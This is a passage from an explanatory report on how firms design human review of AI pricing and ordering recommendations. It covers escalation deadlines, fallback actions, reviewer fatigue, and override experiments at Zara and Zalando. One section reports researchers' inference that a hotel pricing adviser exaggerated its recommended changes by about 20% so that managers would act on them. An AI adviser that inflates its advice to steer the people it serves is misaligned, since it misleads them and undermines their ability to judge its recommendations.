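In the paper's example, converted to dollars, a search costs $1, each period of delay costs $10, and answering takes $10 of the manager's time. She is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods, and a successful search saves $30 in delay and her time. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success and is worth $1.29, so the agent should continue. After five, the chance is 2.2% and the search is worth $0.67, less than it costs, so the agent should stop.

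The more it costs to interrupt the manager, the longer the agent should search before asking. If an interruption costs up to $15, the agent should ask at once, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. At $30, it should ask after one failed search, and at $80, after three. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the manager's answer.

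When several agents share one manager, scoring each question separately does not always give the best order for her to answer them. In the paper's example, question A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent and probably needs the manager. With only these two, she should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only she can answer, she should start with B while A's agent searches the records, because a successful search will free her for the third question.

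Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for asking. But a version that ignored the delays between tasks came within 1.24% of the best, so a manager with only a few agents may not need the full method. With 48 tasks, the full method saved about 12% compared with that version.

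The researchers also tried the policy with AI agents that chose suppliers. The policy had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely from set to set.

The model assumes that all answers and successful searches are correct, that the firm knows the chance of success, and that the manager answers at most one question per period. It also assumes that whether she is busy now is unrelated to whether she will be busy next period, which is unrealistic during a disruption. The agents never act on a guess, so the model cannot show what an agent should do if the manager doesn't answer in time.

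### Authority, deadlines and deputies

Each escalation needs a person with the authority to decide, a deadline and a deputy. A firm might start with something like this:

| Who answers | What they may decide | Usual deadline | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Prices up to 10% outside the AI's range; orders up to $25,000 | 1 hour | Another planner on the shift |
| Supply manager | Orders up to $250,000; a change of supplier | 3 hours | Manager of another product group |
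| Operations director | Larger orders; the allocation rule in a shortage | Same day | Another director |

The system should send a case straight to the lowest level that can settle it. If a $100,000 order goes to a planner who has to pass it to her manager, the case waits in two queues. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff complained about alerts that did not fit their role. They also tended to dismiss alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else.

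The firm should set a deadline by working back from the time of the action. If a lorry leaves at 4pm and takes an hour to load, someone has to decide by 3pm. If the deputy needs 45 minutes, an unanswered case should pass to the deputy at 2.15pm. A case that arises at 2.30pm should go to the first person and the deputy at once. The deadline also has to allow for time in the queue, because a one-hour deadline is of little use if a third of cases wait longer than that.

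A deputy helps when the first person is ill or in a meeting. But when the whole team is overloaded, passing cases to deputies only moves them from one queue to another, and more cases will end in the fallback action.

### Three fallback actions

If nobody answers an escalation, the system can keep the last value, take a cautious option or go ahead with the AI's proposal. The best choice depends on the decision.

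Suppose the coat shop's AI recommends cutting a €120 coat to €72, below the €90 minimum it may set without approval. A short wait costs little. In the earlier example, choosing 40% off instead of 20% cost the shop €1,680 over six weeks, or about €40 a day. The shop should normally keep the current price overnight, since it can still cut the price tomorrow but cannot take back a discount from customers who have already bought. If the current price may itself be a mistake, such as a £0.01 price that software has just set, the seller should return to the last price that passed its limits.

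Holding a purchase order can be expensive. Suppose the AI proposes ordering 1,000 air filters for next week instead of the usual 400, and the shop has none left. The AI estimates a 70% chance that demand will be 1,000 and a 30% chance that it will be 400. Each missed sale costs $10, and each leftover filter costs $8.

| Fallback | Price of a coat | Order for filters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | €120: best for a short wait if the old price is sound | 400 filters: expected loss of $4,200 |
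| Take the cautious option | €90: better if the wait may last weeks | 1,000 filters, with the right to cancel 600 by Wednesday for a $300 fee: costs $300 if someone answers in time |
| Proceed | €72: reasonable only if the shop can raise the price again | 1,000 filters: expected loss of $1,440 |

The cautious order works because it gives the planner more time. Ordering 700 filters as a compromise would have an expected loss of $2,820, almost twice the expected loss of proceeding. Blocking the order, which IMDA suggests as the default, would have an expected loss of $8,200.

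Proceeding with the AI's order can therefore be the right fallback even when the AI was right to escalate. A possible loss of $1,440 easily justifies a review. But once the deadline has passed, the choice is between the AI's order and the usual one, and the AI's order is better if the chance of high demand is above 44%.

A fallback that suits one case can also do harm when hundreds of cases use it at once. One driverless car that stops and waits for help is a nuisance, but many can block a city's streets. If a grocer's AI escalates 200 orders after a port closure and gets no answer, holding them all may empty the shelves, and placing them all may cost far too much. The grocer should therefore limit the total value of orders that can go ahead without an answer, and place orders first for the products that will run out soonest.

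### Tired reviewers and too many alerts

Reviewers may also make worse decisions when they are tired, though the field evidence is mixed. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 small-business loans at a Chinese lender where an AI recommended terms and 24 loan officers made the final decisions. The profit that officers added to the AI's recommendations was lower by an estimated 0.23% of the amount lent in the busiest hours and by about 0.38% around public holidays. These drops are 3.8% and 6.2% of a standard deviation, so they are small compared with the differences between loans. But the officers added only 0.21% on average, so the drop in the busiest hours would cancel most of their contribution.

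The researchers inferred fatigue from the time and date, and had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned. Both effects were statistically significant only in the second half of 2024, after the lender began judging officers on defaults as well as the number of loans. The researchers suggest that the new policy made decisions more tiring, but the pattern may be unreliable.

At another bank, an algorithm handled straightforward requests to restructure loans, and 30 officers decided the rest, averaging 46 a day each. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, estimate that the approval rate for a typical request fell from 36% before 11am to 32% between noon and 2pm, recovered, and fell again after 5pm. They estimate that decision fatigue cost the bank $509,023 in one month, but this figure is modelled and rests on only about 32 additional loans being repaid.

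Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign of decision fatigue among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and main tests in advance. One test compared nurses near the end of a shift with nurses who had just started, at the same time of day, because different kinds of cases may come in at different hours.

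There is better evidence that people respond less when they get too many alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.2 million reminders sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. The study compares clinicians with one another, so it cannot prove that more reminders caused the lower acceptance, and clinicians may have been right to reject some reminders.

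*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff ignored alarms or switched them off. A firm should therefore remove repeated escalations before it considers what time of day to send the rest. Once a merchandiser has rejected a price cut, the AI should not send her the same proposal an hour later unless something relevant has changed.

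## Designing the review and the override

A reviewer may have only a few minutes for each escalated case, so her answer depends heavily on what she sees first and how much work each reply takes. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 air filters instead of the usual 400, a message that reads only "Order 1,000 filters?" above two buttons gives the reviewer no grounds for agreeing or disagreeing.

### What belongs on the screen

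The planner needs to see the recommendation beside the next-best options, with the likely result of each. An average is not enough, because it hides how badly an option could turn out. With the costs used earlier, her options look like this:

| Order | Loss if customers want 1,000 (70% chance) | Loss if they want 400 (30% chance) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filters (recommended) | $0 | $4,800 | $1,440 |
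| 700 filters | $3,000 | $2,400 | $2,820 |
| 400 filters | $6,000 | $0 | $4,200 |

She also needs to know why the case reached her. If the size of the order triggered the review, she should look for a misplaced digit or a duplicated order. If the review was triggered because two forecasts differed, she should think about demand instead.

The screen should list what the forecast includes and leaves out. For example, the forecast might include the weather and the shop's own promotions, but not competitors' stock or anything a supplier has said this week. Such a list could have helped the planners at the European grocer who adjusted for weather that the AI had already counted.

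The planner's job is much easier if she also knows that 1,000 filters is a better order than 400 whenever the chance of high demand is above 44%. The AI's estimate is 70%, so she doesn't have to produce her own forecast. She only has to decide whether she knows something that would lower that to below 44%. A call from a garage chain cancelling its usual order might do that, but a vague feeling that 1,000 is a lot of filters should not.

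### Zara's price cuts

The choice of numbers shown on a screen can strongly affect the prices managers set, as it did at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Its country managers used to set clearance prices from a weekly report of stock, sales and the time it would take to sell out at the current rate. If the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, they cut the price. They also liked to merge groups of products under one price, which left them with fewer prices to set.

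Zara then built a system that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a controlled trial in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6% (Caro and Gallien, 2011, *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*). Zara expected managers elsewhere to follow the recommendations willingly, since their pay rose with the revenue they generated.

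Many didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013. In the first, managers responded to the recommendations as follows:

| Manager's decision | Countries with Zara's own stores (34) | Franchise countries (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

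The system's median recommendation was no price cut, while the median cut managers chose was 19.9%. Managers were also more likely to depart from a recommendation when stock was selling slowly. In the countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week needed to sell out raised the chance that they would do so by about 0.9 percentage points.

The managers seem to have kept using their old rule. The new screen made that easy because Zara had modelled it on the old reports, with stock and sales figures at the top. Maximising revenue can mean leaving some clothes unsold, which looks like failure to someone watching a stock count.

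Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011, it added a revenue score:

score = 100 × clearance revenue so far / value of the starting stock at full price

If the coat shop starts with 300 coats at €120 and takes €21,600, its score is 60. But a merchandiser can't tell from that number alone whether she has done well. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's score for the same products in the same week of the previous year, along with the final score for that season.

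The revenue score did not significantly change average adherence in the franchises, compared with Zara's own stores. After Zara added last year's score, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points. It rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most.

This is weaker evidence than the 2008 trial. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, and the own-store managers, who served as the comparison group, had helped design the changes. People with unusually high or low adherence in one period also tend to move back towards the average in the next, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Revenue scores improved too, but the study can't show how much of that came from higher adherence. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations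 on average.

Still, a reference point is easy to add, and people are unlikely to act on a number they can't interpret. Based on the study, IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) also recommends showing managers the forecasts for different actions side by side and giving them fewer choices to make at once.

A firm that copies Zara's score should check that it measures the right thing. The coat shop scores 60 with a 40% discount and 51 with a 20% discount. Yet the smaller discount leaves the shop €1,680 better off, because it can sell the remaining coats next autumn. A merchandiser who saw these scores on Zara's screen would have good reason to choose the 40% discount. The coat shop's score should therefore include the value of unsold stock.

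### The customers a price rise drives away

Pharmacy managers in China made the opposite mistake to Zara's. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers adjust prices. The managers began to do so after two months, mostly raising the prices of expensive drugs, and the chain lost significant sales and revenue. The managers lost money too, because they received a share of their store's revenue.

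Iris Wang, one of the researchers, explains in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that a manager who raises a price sees the higher margin immediately but tends to underestimate how many customers will leave. Suppose a store sells 100 boxes of a drug at ¥50 each. If raising the price to ¥55 cuts sales to 85 boxes, revenue drops from ¥5,000 to ¥4,675. The manager can see the extra ¥5 on every receipt but has no record of the 15 boxes that customers bought elsewhere.

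In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants also tended to raise prices, and they raised them more when they had to click to see how price affected demand than when the information was already on the screen. Anything that might change the decision should therefore be visible from the start. Background material can stay behind a click to keep the screen simple. For a proposed 10% rise, one line would be enough: "This increases revenue only if you lose fewer than one sale in eleven."

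Wang suggests labelling the products whose sales are most sensitive to price. A label takes up less space than a demand curve and shows managers where a price rise is riskiest.

The losses were concentrated among less experienced managers, and Gies College of Business reports no significant loss among experienced ones. That is a reason to withhold the right to override from new managers until they have had some practice. The lack of a significant loss is only a weak reason to give experienced managers that right, because the chain would still need evidence that their local knowledge produced a gain.

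### Asking for the person's price first

A reviewer who sees the AI's price before forming a view may settle near it. One way to prevent this is to ask for the reviewer's price first. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did this in an experiment at a US metals retailer whose salespeople priced each order individually for business customers (*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*).

The researchers fitted a separate model to each salesperson's past prices. Each model used data such as the cost of the metal, the weight of the order and how often the customer bought, but not what the customer had said on the phone. The models' advantage was consistency. A salesperson might charge two similar customers different prices because she had lost a sale that morning, while her model would apply her usual approach to both.

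For every quote, the salesperson entered her own price without knowing whether she would receive a recommendation, and then got an email. For a randomly chosen 58% of quotes, the email showed the model's price beside hers, with buttons to accept the model's price, keep her own or edit it. For the rest, it asked her to confirm or edit her price without showing the model's. Salespeople therefore took a second look at their prices in both groups of quotes, so a second look alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

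The experiment covered 2,075 quotes over eight working days. Average profit per product line was $105.11 with recommendations and $94.16 without, which the researchers reported as an 11% gain. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profits on accepted quotes.

The true gain may well be smaller. Salespeople accepted the model's price or moved towards it on only 19% of quotes, and in the researchers' simulation, using the model's price for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9%. Occasional use of the model is unlikely to achieve twice as much as constant use, unless salespeople were very good at choosing when to use it. Eight days is also a short time in a business where many quotes earn nothing and a few earn a lot.

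In the simulation, sending each quote to either the model or the salesperson, depending on which a second model predicted would do better, raised profit by 7.8%. The salespeople mostly got complicated orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed cutting. Columbia Business School adds new customers to the cases where a person helps. A firm could let the model price routine repeat orders and reserve its salespeople's time, and their right to override the model, for the rest.

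Asking reviewers for their own price before showing them the AI's also leaves the firm with three prices for every case: the reviewer's, the AI's and the final one. Without the reviewer's own price, the firm can't tell whether someone who accepted the AI's recommendation agreed with it or never thought about it.

But there are arguments against having reviewers set a price before they see the model's. People may be reluctant to abandon a price once they have committed to it, which could be why the salespeople so rarely changed theirs. The experiment can't show whether this was the reason, because nobody saw the model's price first. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also cite studies of sales forecasting in which accuracy improved when experts started with the model's forecast and adjusted it. And a reviewer who has no idea what the price should be will have to guess.

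Having reviewers work out their own price before they see the AI's also takes time. In the earlier example, five reviewers handled 240 cases a day at 6 minutes each, which filled 80% of their time. If this step adds 2 minutes to each case, the load rises to 107% and the queue never clears. Using it in a random tenth of cases would raise the load to only 83% and show how often the reviewers' independent prices differ from the AI's.

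For the other cases, the firm can ask the reviewer for information instead of a price. A question such as "Do you know of anything that will change demand for this product?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the firm can show the AI's price straight afterwards.

### What each answer costs the reviewer

If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification, the designer has largely made the decision. Suppose a reviewer handles 48 cases a day and an override takes five minutes longer than an acceptance. Overriding a quarter of them adds an hour to her workday, while the firm gets the benefit of the better decisions.

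In the hotels studied by Garcia and colleagues, accepting a recommended price took one click, while setting any other price took several steps. The hotels were mostly family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and pricing was a small part of the manager's week. On a given day, managers changed fewer than 1% of prices when the recommendation hadn't moved since their last update, and about 11% when it had moved by more than 10%.

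The 84% figure for how often they copied the recommendation covers only rooms whose price had initially matched it. Across all price changes, they copied the recommendation 67% of the time on average, or 86% when it had moved by more than 10%.

The metals retailer's email had a button for each answer, and its salespeople usually kept their own prices. Effort can't explain the whole difference in adherence between the two studies, because they measured it differently and a salesperson on the phone to a customer knows things that a hotel manager may not. But it would be unwise to treat either rate as a measure of trust in the software.

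A fairer design would put a button beside each of the best two or three options, including the current price, so that each takes one click. If the firm wants a reason, it should ask for one whichever option the reviewer picks, and only when the stakes justify the time. A 3% price change might need no explanation, but a 30% change needs one even if the AI proposed it. An auto-accept setting, such as the one in RealPage's rent-setting software, favors the AI's recommendation even more than a one-click accept button does, because the recommendation takes effect without a click.

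Unequal effort can also distort the recommendation. The company that supplied the hotels' recommendations advertised its clients' revenue gains, so it wanted managers to change prices more often than they did. Garcia and colleagues argue that the company therefore had a reason to exaggerate its recommendations, because a busy manager is more likely to react to a big change than a small one. They estimate that recommended changes were about 20% too large on average. If the best price was €10 above the current price, the company would on average recommend a rise of €12.

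The managers appear to have suspected some exaggeration. When they typed in their own prices, they changed them by an average of only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. But when they clicked to accept a recommendation, they accepted the exaggeration too. The researchers had no access to the pricing algorithm and inferred the 20% from a model of how managers behave, so the exaggeration is a plausible explanation, not an observed practice.

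The remedy is to show the AI's best estimate of the price and, separately next to it, the likely cost of each day of delay. A manager who sees "€10 higher; waiting costs about €40 a day" has a reason to act today without the price being distorted.

The researchers attribute about 80% of the estimated gain from letting the algorithm set prices to more frequent price changes. A hotel could get much of that by letting the algorithm change prices within a range and asking the manager instead to report information the algorithm doesn't have, such as that the chef is on leave.

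### Reasons, size limits and feedback

Once people can override, a firm has three mild ways to improve how they do it. It can record their reasons, limit the size of the change or show them the results. (It can also block individual overrides that look poor, but for that it needs a way to recognise them.)

Recorded reasons for overrides are most useful for improving the AI. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite five studies in which learning why people departed from an algorithm led to a better algorithm. If buyers keep giving the reason "supplier reports strong sales elsewhere", the firm can start collecting that information from suppliers. A short list of reasons is quicker to complete than a text box and easier to analyse, though hurried staff may always pick the first one. Reasons are less useful for catching bad motives. For example, the car-parts managers who cut stock to please store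 owners would have been unlikely to give that as their reason.

Limiting the size of overrides reduces the damage from a bad one. The loss from a wrong price grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the largest permitted change cuts the worst loss by about three quarters. A limit would have suited the pharmacy chain, whose managers were guessing at demand.

Whether a cap on overrides would suit other firms depends on which overrides contain information, and the studies that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review have conflicting results. In one study, departures from the recommended process helped only when they were small, and in another, only when they were large. There is a good argument for the second pattern in forecasting, since a planner who changes a forecast from 400 to 410 probably has no new information, while one who changes it to zero may know that the product has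 been recalled. A 10% cap would allow the first change but block the second. It is therefore safer to discourage tiny overrides and send large ones to a second person instead of forbidding them.

Laboratory participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its answer, even slightly. A firm whose staff distrust the AI might therefore allow small changes that do little harm, even if they don't improve the decisions.

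Feedback takes longer to work but can make people better at the task. In the pharmacy researchers' laboratory experiments, repeated decisions with real-time feedback appeared to reduce the tendency to raise prices. Recommendations alone may not teach people much. Salespeople at the metals retailer saw the model's prices repeatedly over the eight days, but the gap between their first prices and the model's did not shrink.

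Real feedback is incomplete, however, because a manager who raises the AI's price learns how much she sold at the higher price but not how much she would have sold at the AI's. If sales were good, she may credit her own judgement when the cause was the weather. She can compare the result with last year's, but the weather was different then.

### When one cure makes the other error worse

A change that makes people follow good recommendations more often will usually make them follow bad ones more often too. This is a risk when firms treat low adherence as the problem and try to raise it, as they often do.

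Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 good and 100 bad. Reviewers reject 180 of the good ones at a cost of $50 each and accept 50 of the bad ones at a cost of $600 each, for a total loss of $39,000. After the firm redesigns the screen to make accepting easier, reviewers reject only 90 good recommendations but accept 75 bad ones. Adherence rises from 77% to 88.5%, which will look like success in a monthly report, but the loss rises to $49,500. If a bad recommendation cost only $100, the same redesign would have cut the loss from $14,000 to $12,000.

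Most of the changes discussed here involve a similar trade:

| Change | Error it may reduce | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| One-click acceptance | Ignoring good recommendations | Accepting bad ones unread |
| A written reason for each override | Careless overrides | Accepting bad recommendations to avoid the writing |
| The person's price first | Copying the AI | Keeping a first price that was worse |
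| A cap on the size of overrides | Large mistakes by people | Corrections that are too small when the AI is badly wrong |

The solution is to give reviewers information that helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones, instead of a general reason to trust or distrust the AI. For example, a planner can use a list of the forecast's inputs to check whether she knows something the forecast leaves out. She should leave the forecast alone if she has only seen the weather report, which is already an input, but speak up if a supplier has called with news that isn't. A message that the AI is "95% accurate" encourages her to trust the forecast equally in both cases.

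The same pressure can also lead different people to opposite errors. When Zara's own-store managers had one more price to set within a product group, they were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from a recommendation, apparently because they returned to their old habit of merging prices. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to depart from one, perhaps because they were glad to leave the work to the system. An average across both groups would have hidden much of this difference, so a firm that changes its screen should measure the effect on each group of reviewers separately.

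## Checking the overrides themselves

A firm can also check each override before it takes effect. The software that recommends a price has already forecast sales at other prices, so it can estimate what the manager's price would earn and flag overrides that look harmful. Zalando tested this in two field experiments by blocking some of its managers' price changes and measuring the effect on sales and profit.

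### How managers change prices at Zalando

Every week, Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower a price further but can't raise it. They follow fashion closely and change only the prices they think they can improve. According to Huelden and colleagues, the managers' overrides accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

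A category manager sets the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. Suppose a coat is selling slowly in Germany, so the manager takes 30% off everywhere. In Poland, 100 people would have paid the full €120. At €84, 120 people buy the coat, and Polish revenue is €10,080 instead of €12,000. A manager watching the German figures may never notice the lost revenue.

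Pricing managers in each country then approve the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, so a second person approves every override without reviewing the individual price.

### Predicting which overrides will do harm

Zalando ranked the overrides by expected margin difference, which compares the profit margin its forecasts predict at the manager's price with the margin they predict at the algorithm's price. A simple version for the coat shop would be

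override score = predicted profit at the person's price − predicted profit at the AI's price

If the AI chooses 20% off and the merchandiser changes it to 40%, the score is €21,600 − €23,280, or −€1,680.

The algorithm looks for the most profitable price within limits on the size of a discount and on how far a price may move in a week. A manager can exceed those limits, so an override can score above zero. If the forecast favours 50% off and a limit stops the algorithm at 30%, a manager who chooses 50% gets a positive score. Huelden and colleagues believe some overrides do so well because the forecast supports the deeper discount and the manager's judgement makes it safer to exceed the limit, but they did not test this explanation.

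The score does not reflect anything the forecast leaves out. If a manager hears that a rival is about to launch a cheaper version of a jacket, cutting the price today may be right and still score badly. The score is still useful because she needs a much better reason to accept a predicted loss of €1,680 than a predicted loss of €20.

### Blocking the overrides with the worst scores

For the first experiment, Zalando used only overrides from the bottom half of the ranking, because blocking those seemed less risky. They covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 combinations of product and country. Zalando grouped similar products together, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another, which would distort a comparison between the two. For 15 days, the software blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen half of the groups and applied them as usual in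 the rest. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 36% (30% as a change in logarithms) and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The ranking also worked within this sample, since the profit gain from blocking was 58% smaller for overrides with better scores than for those with worse scores.

Huelden and colleagues calculated the 237% by dividing the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made without the block, so profit did not necessarily more than triple. They note that one half of the sample would have made a loss. The figure could mean that blocking the overrides raised a total profit of €100 to €337, or that it turned a total loss of €100 into a profit of €137.

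### Blocking every override

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time, the software blocked all overrides in the treated groups, whatever their scores. The table shows how blocking changed the results for products with overrides. The ranges come from the researchers' standard errors.

| | First experiment: worst-scoring half | Second experiment: all overrides | Second experiment: worse half | Second experiment: better half |
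|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −65.2% | −39.4% | −26.9% | −49.6% |
| Revenue | −60.3% | −38.1% | −20.9% | −51.2% |
| Profit | +236.5% | −12.7% | +10.5% | −32.1% |
| 95% range for profit | +178% to +295% | −29% to +4% | −9% to +30% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking every override raised the prices of these products by about 14% and cut their revenue by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. This is weak evidence that the overrides had no effect on profit, because the uncertainty range includes a fall of more than a quarter. Only about 7% of product and country combinations had an approved override, and Zalando's revenue and profit across all its products did not clearly change either.

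The average also hides opposite results. Blocking the better half of the overrides cut profit by 32%, so those overrides had been making Zalando money. Blocking the worse half may have raised profit, but the gain could be due to chance.

The worse half contains the same kind of override as the first experiment, yet the estimated gain is 10.5% instead of 237%. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the later experiment had too little data to detect the effect. But even the top of the estimate's range is only 30%, so a lack of data cannot explain the whole gap. The overrides in the first experiment were much deeper price cuts, and percentage changes become very large when the starting profit is near zero. A forecast may help other retailers sort good overrides from bad ones, but they should not expect it to triple their profit.

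### What two weeks of profit leave out

Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and a two-week experiment may end before the benefit appears. Suppose a shop has 100 jackets that cost it €96 each. At the manager's price of €100, all of them sell within two weeks, for a profit of €400. At the algorithm's price of €136, only 35 sell, but the profit is €1,400. Blocking the override seems to gain €1,000.

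But the shop still has 65 jackets. If it eventually sells them for less than about €81 each, it would have done better to accept the manager's price. These invented figures roughly match the changes in price, sales and profit in the first experiment, so the example could apply to Zalando. A firm should include the expected value of leftover stock in the score, and follow the products to the end of the season before deciding which overrides to stop.

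### From a score to a procedure

The software can prompt the manager for a reason for a doubtful override or send it to a second person instead of blocking it. The best option depends on the average loss from past overrides with similar scores.

Suppose giving a reason takes €1 of the manager's time and leads her to withdraw 10% of her overrides. A second person costs €15 and stops 50%. If the overrides they stop are typical of the group, asking for a reason pays for itself once the average loss exceeds €10. A second person does better than the question when

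50% of the average loss − €15 > 10% of the average loss − €1

which is true above €35. The procedure would then be:

| Average loss from similar overrides | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Under €10 | Applies the override at once |
| €10 to €35 | Asks for a reason, then applies the override unless the manager withdraws it |
| Over €35 | Holds the override and sends it to a second person with the manager's reason |

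These are actual losses, which may differ from the predicted ones. If overrides with a predicted loss of €100 turn out to lose €50 on average, the thresholds for the predicted loss should be €20 and €70.

The software should display a question about the assumption that matters most. The merchandiser's 40% discount is a mistake only if the leftover coats would net more than about €30.50 each next autumn, and the forecast is €46. The question could therefore be whether she has a reason to expect less than €30.50. "This style is going out of fashion" would be a good answer, but "They're selling slowly" would not, because the forecast already includes recent sales.

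A manager who discounts 500 different raincoats because she expects a dry spring has made one decision, so the software should ask her to justify it only once. It should still calculate the score separately for each country. It could then apply a discount in Germany and hold it in Poland, which would prevent much of the harm from uniform discounts.

The check should compare predicted profits rather than measure how far an override is from the AI's recommendation. If an adviser exaggerates its recommendations, as Garcia and colleagues estimate the hotels' adviser did, a check based on distance would count a manager's correction as an error. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a university's summary of that research, argues that such exaggeration is probably common where people can fall back on a default.

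Zalando's category managers didn't know about the check, so they could not adapt to it. Managers who know about such a check may split a large discount into several small ones to get past it, so the software should add up all the changes to a product before it calculates the score. It should also let through a small random share of the overrides it would normally hold, so that the firm can find out whether those overrides make money.

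### Does the person still have the final say?

On one view, if the software blocks a manager's price and nobody can overrule it, the software alone has decided that price. Managers may then be less willing to use the algorithm, like the participants in Normann and colleagues' experiment who could not override it. The other participants were promised that they would "retain full control", which a firm that blocks overrides could not truthfully promise.

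The other answer is yes, because the firm's managers can have the final say as a group. Zalando's pricing managers could already reject a category manager's discounts, and people still made the decision. People also choose how to calculate the score and where to set the thresholds.

Holding an override for approval makes sense only if someone can release it while it still matters. If a merchandiser wants a discount for Saturday, approval on Monday is too late. Like any other escalation, the procedure needs a deadline, a deputy and a fallback action. The firm can reserve outright blocks for prices that no manager would defend, such as a coat at €0.72 instead of €72.

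The score also shouldn't be used for decisions that people keep because they involve contested values. For example, a supply manager might send infusion pumps to hospitals before supplying the distributor, knowing that this will incur €80,000 in penalties. A check based on profit would flag that as a terrible override, although the firm gave her the decision so that she could weigh the penalties against the hospitals' needs. The software only needs to check that she saw the cost.

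### What overrides teach the algorithm

Sometimes the main benefit of an override is what the algorithm learns from it. Suppose a shop charges €100 for a jacket and sells 50 a week. Its algorithm models weekly sales as 100 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the price in euros, and under that model €100 brings in the most revenue. If sales were really 150 − *p*, the shop would still sell 50 jackets at €100, but the best price would be €75, which would bring in €5,625 a week instead of €5,000.

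As long as the shop charges €100, it can't tell which formula is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a price "uninformative", an idea from a 2012 paper by Broder and Rusmevichientong. A manager can find out by charging €80 for a week, because one formula predicts 60 sales at that price and the other 70.

This helps explain the findings of *Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing*, a 2026 paper by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang. According to a summary by CRA, the consultancy where Cohen works, a manager and an algorithm can do better together than either alone. For this to happen, the manager's judgement must differ enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning, without being so biased that it does more harm than good. The algorithm learns nothing from a manager who always agrees on €100. If she insists on €40 instead, her choice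 also reveals which formula is right, but the shop loses at least €600 a week for as long as she does so.

The paper also finds that timing matters most. Early overrides help by improving what the algorithm learns, while later ones help most when they correct its errors. Suppose the second formula for jacket sales has a 20% chance of being right. Charging €80 for a week then has a 20% chance of gaining €600 and an 80% chance of losing €200. That is an average loss of €40, so in the last week of the season the manager should leave the price alone.

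With eleven weeks left, however, the shop can use what it learns. If the second formula proves right, the shop can charge €75 for the other ten weeks and take an extra €6,250. Trying €80 is now worth an average of €1,210, assuming one week of sales is enough to tell the formulas apart.

An override score based on one week's profit would be −€40 in both cases, so it would undervalue the early override. A firm could allow for this by accepting slightly larger predicted losses early in the season or for products with little sales history. CRA's summary gives no figures for the value of early overrides, so the firm would have to measure that value. The firm could also have the software test prices. The survey describes a method that starts with a period of random prices, which the firm could restrict to a sensible range.

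Random prices also avoid the bias from discounting products that are already selling badly. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* avoids the same bias by using hotel managers' delays in acting on recommendations to estimate how strongly bookings respond to price. If a manager takes a week to act on a recommendation because she is busy, the old price stays for a reason that has little to do with demand. A simpler comparison based on the same delays supported the paper's estimates, but it was noisier and gave consistent results only when the researchers combined data from several hotels.

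The algorithm also has to learn from the price customers actually paid. Suppose it recommends €100, the manager charges €80 and the shop sells 70 jackets. If the records link those 70 sales to the recommended price, the algorithm will overestimate demand at €100 and may recommend an even higher price.

### Reusing old prices in holiday lets

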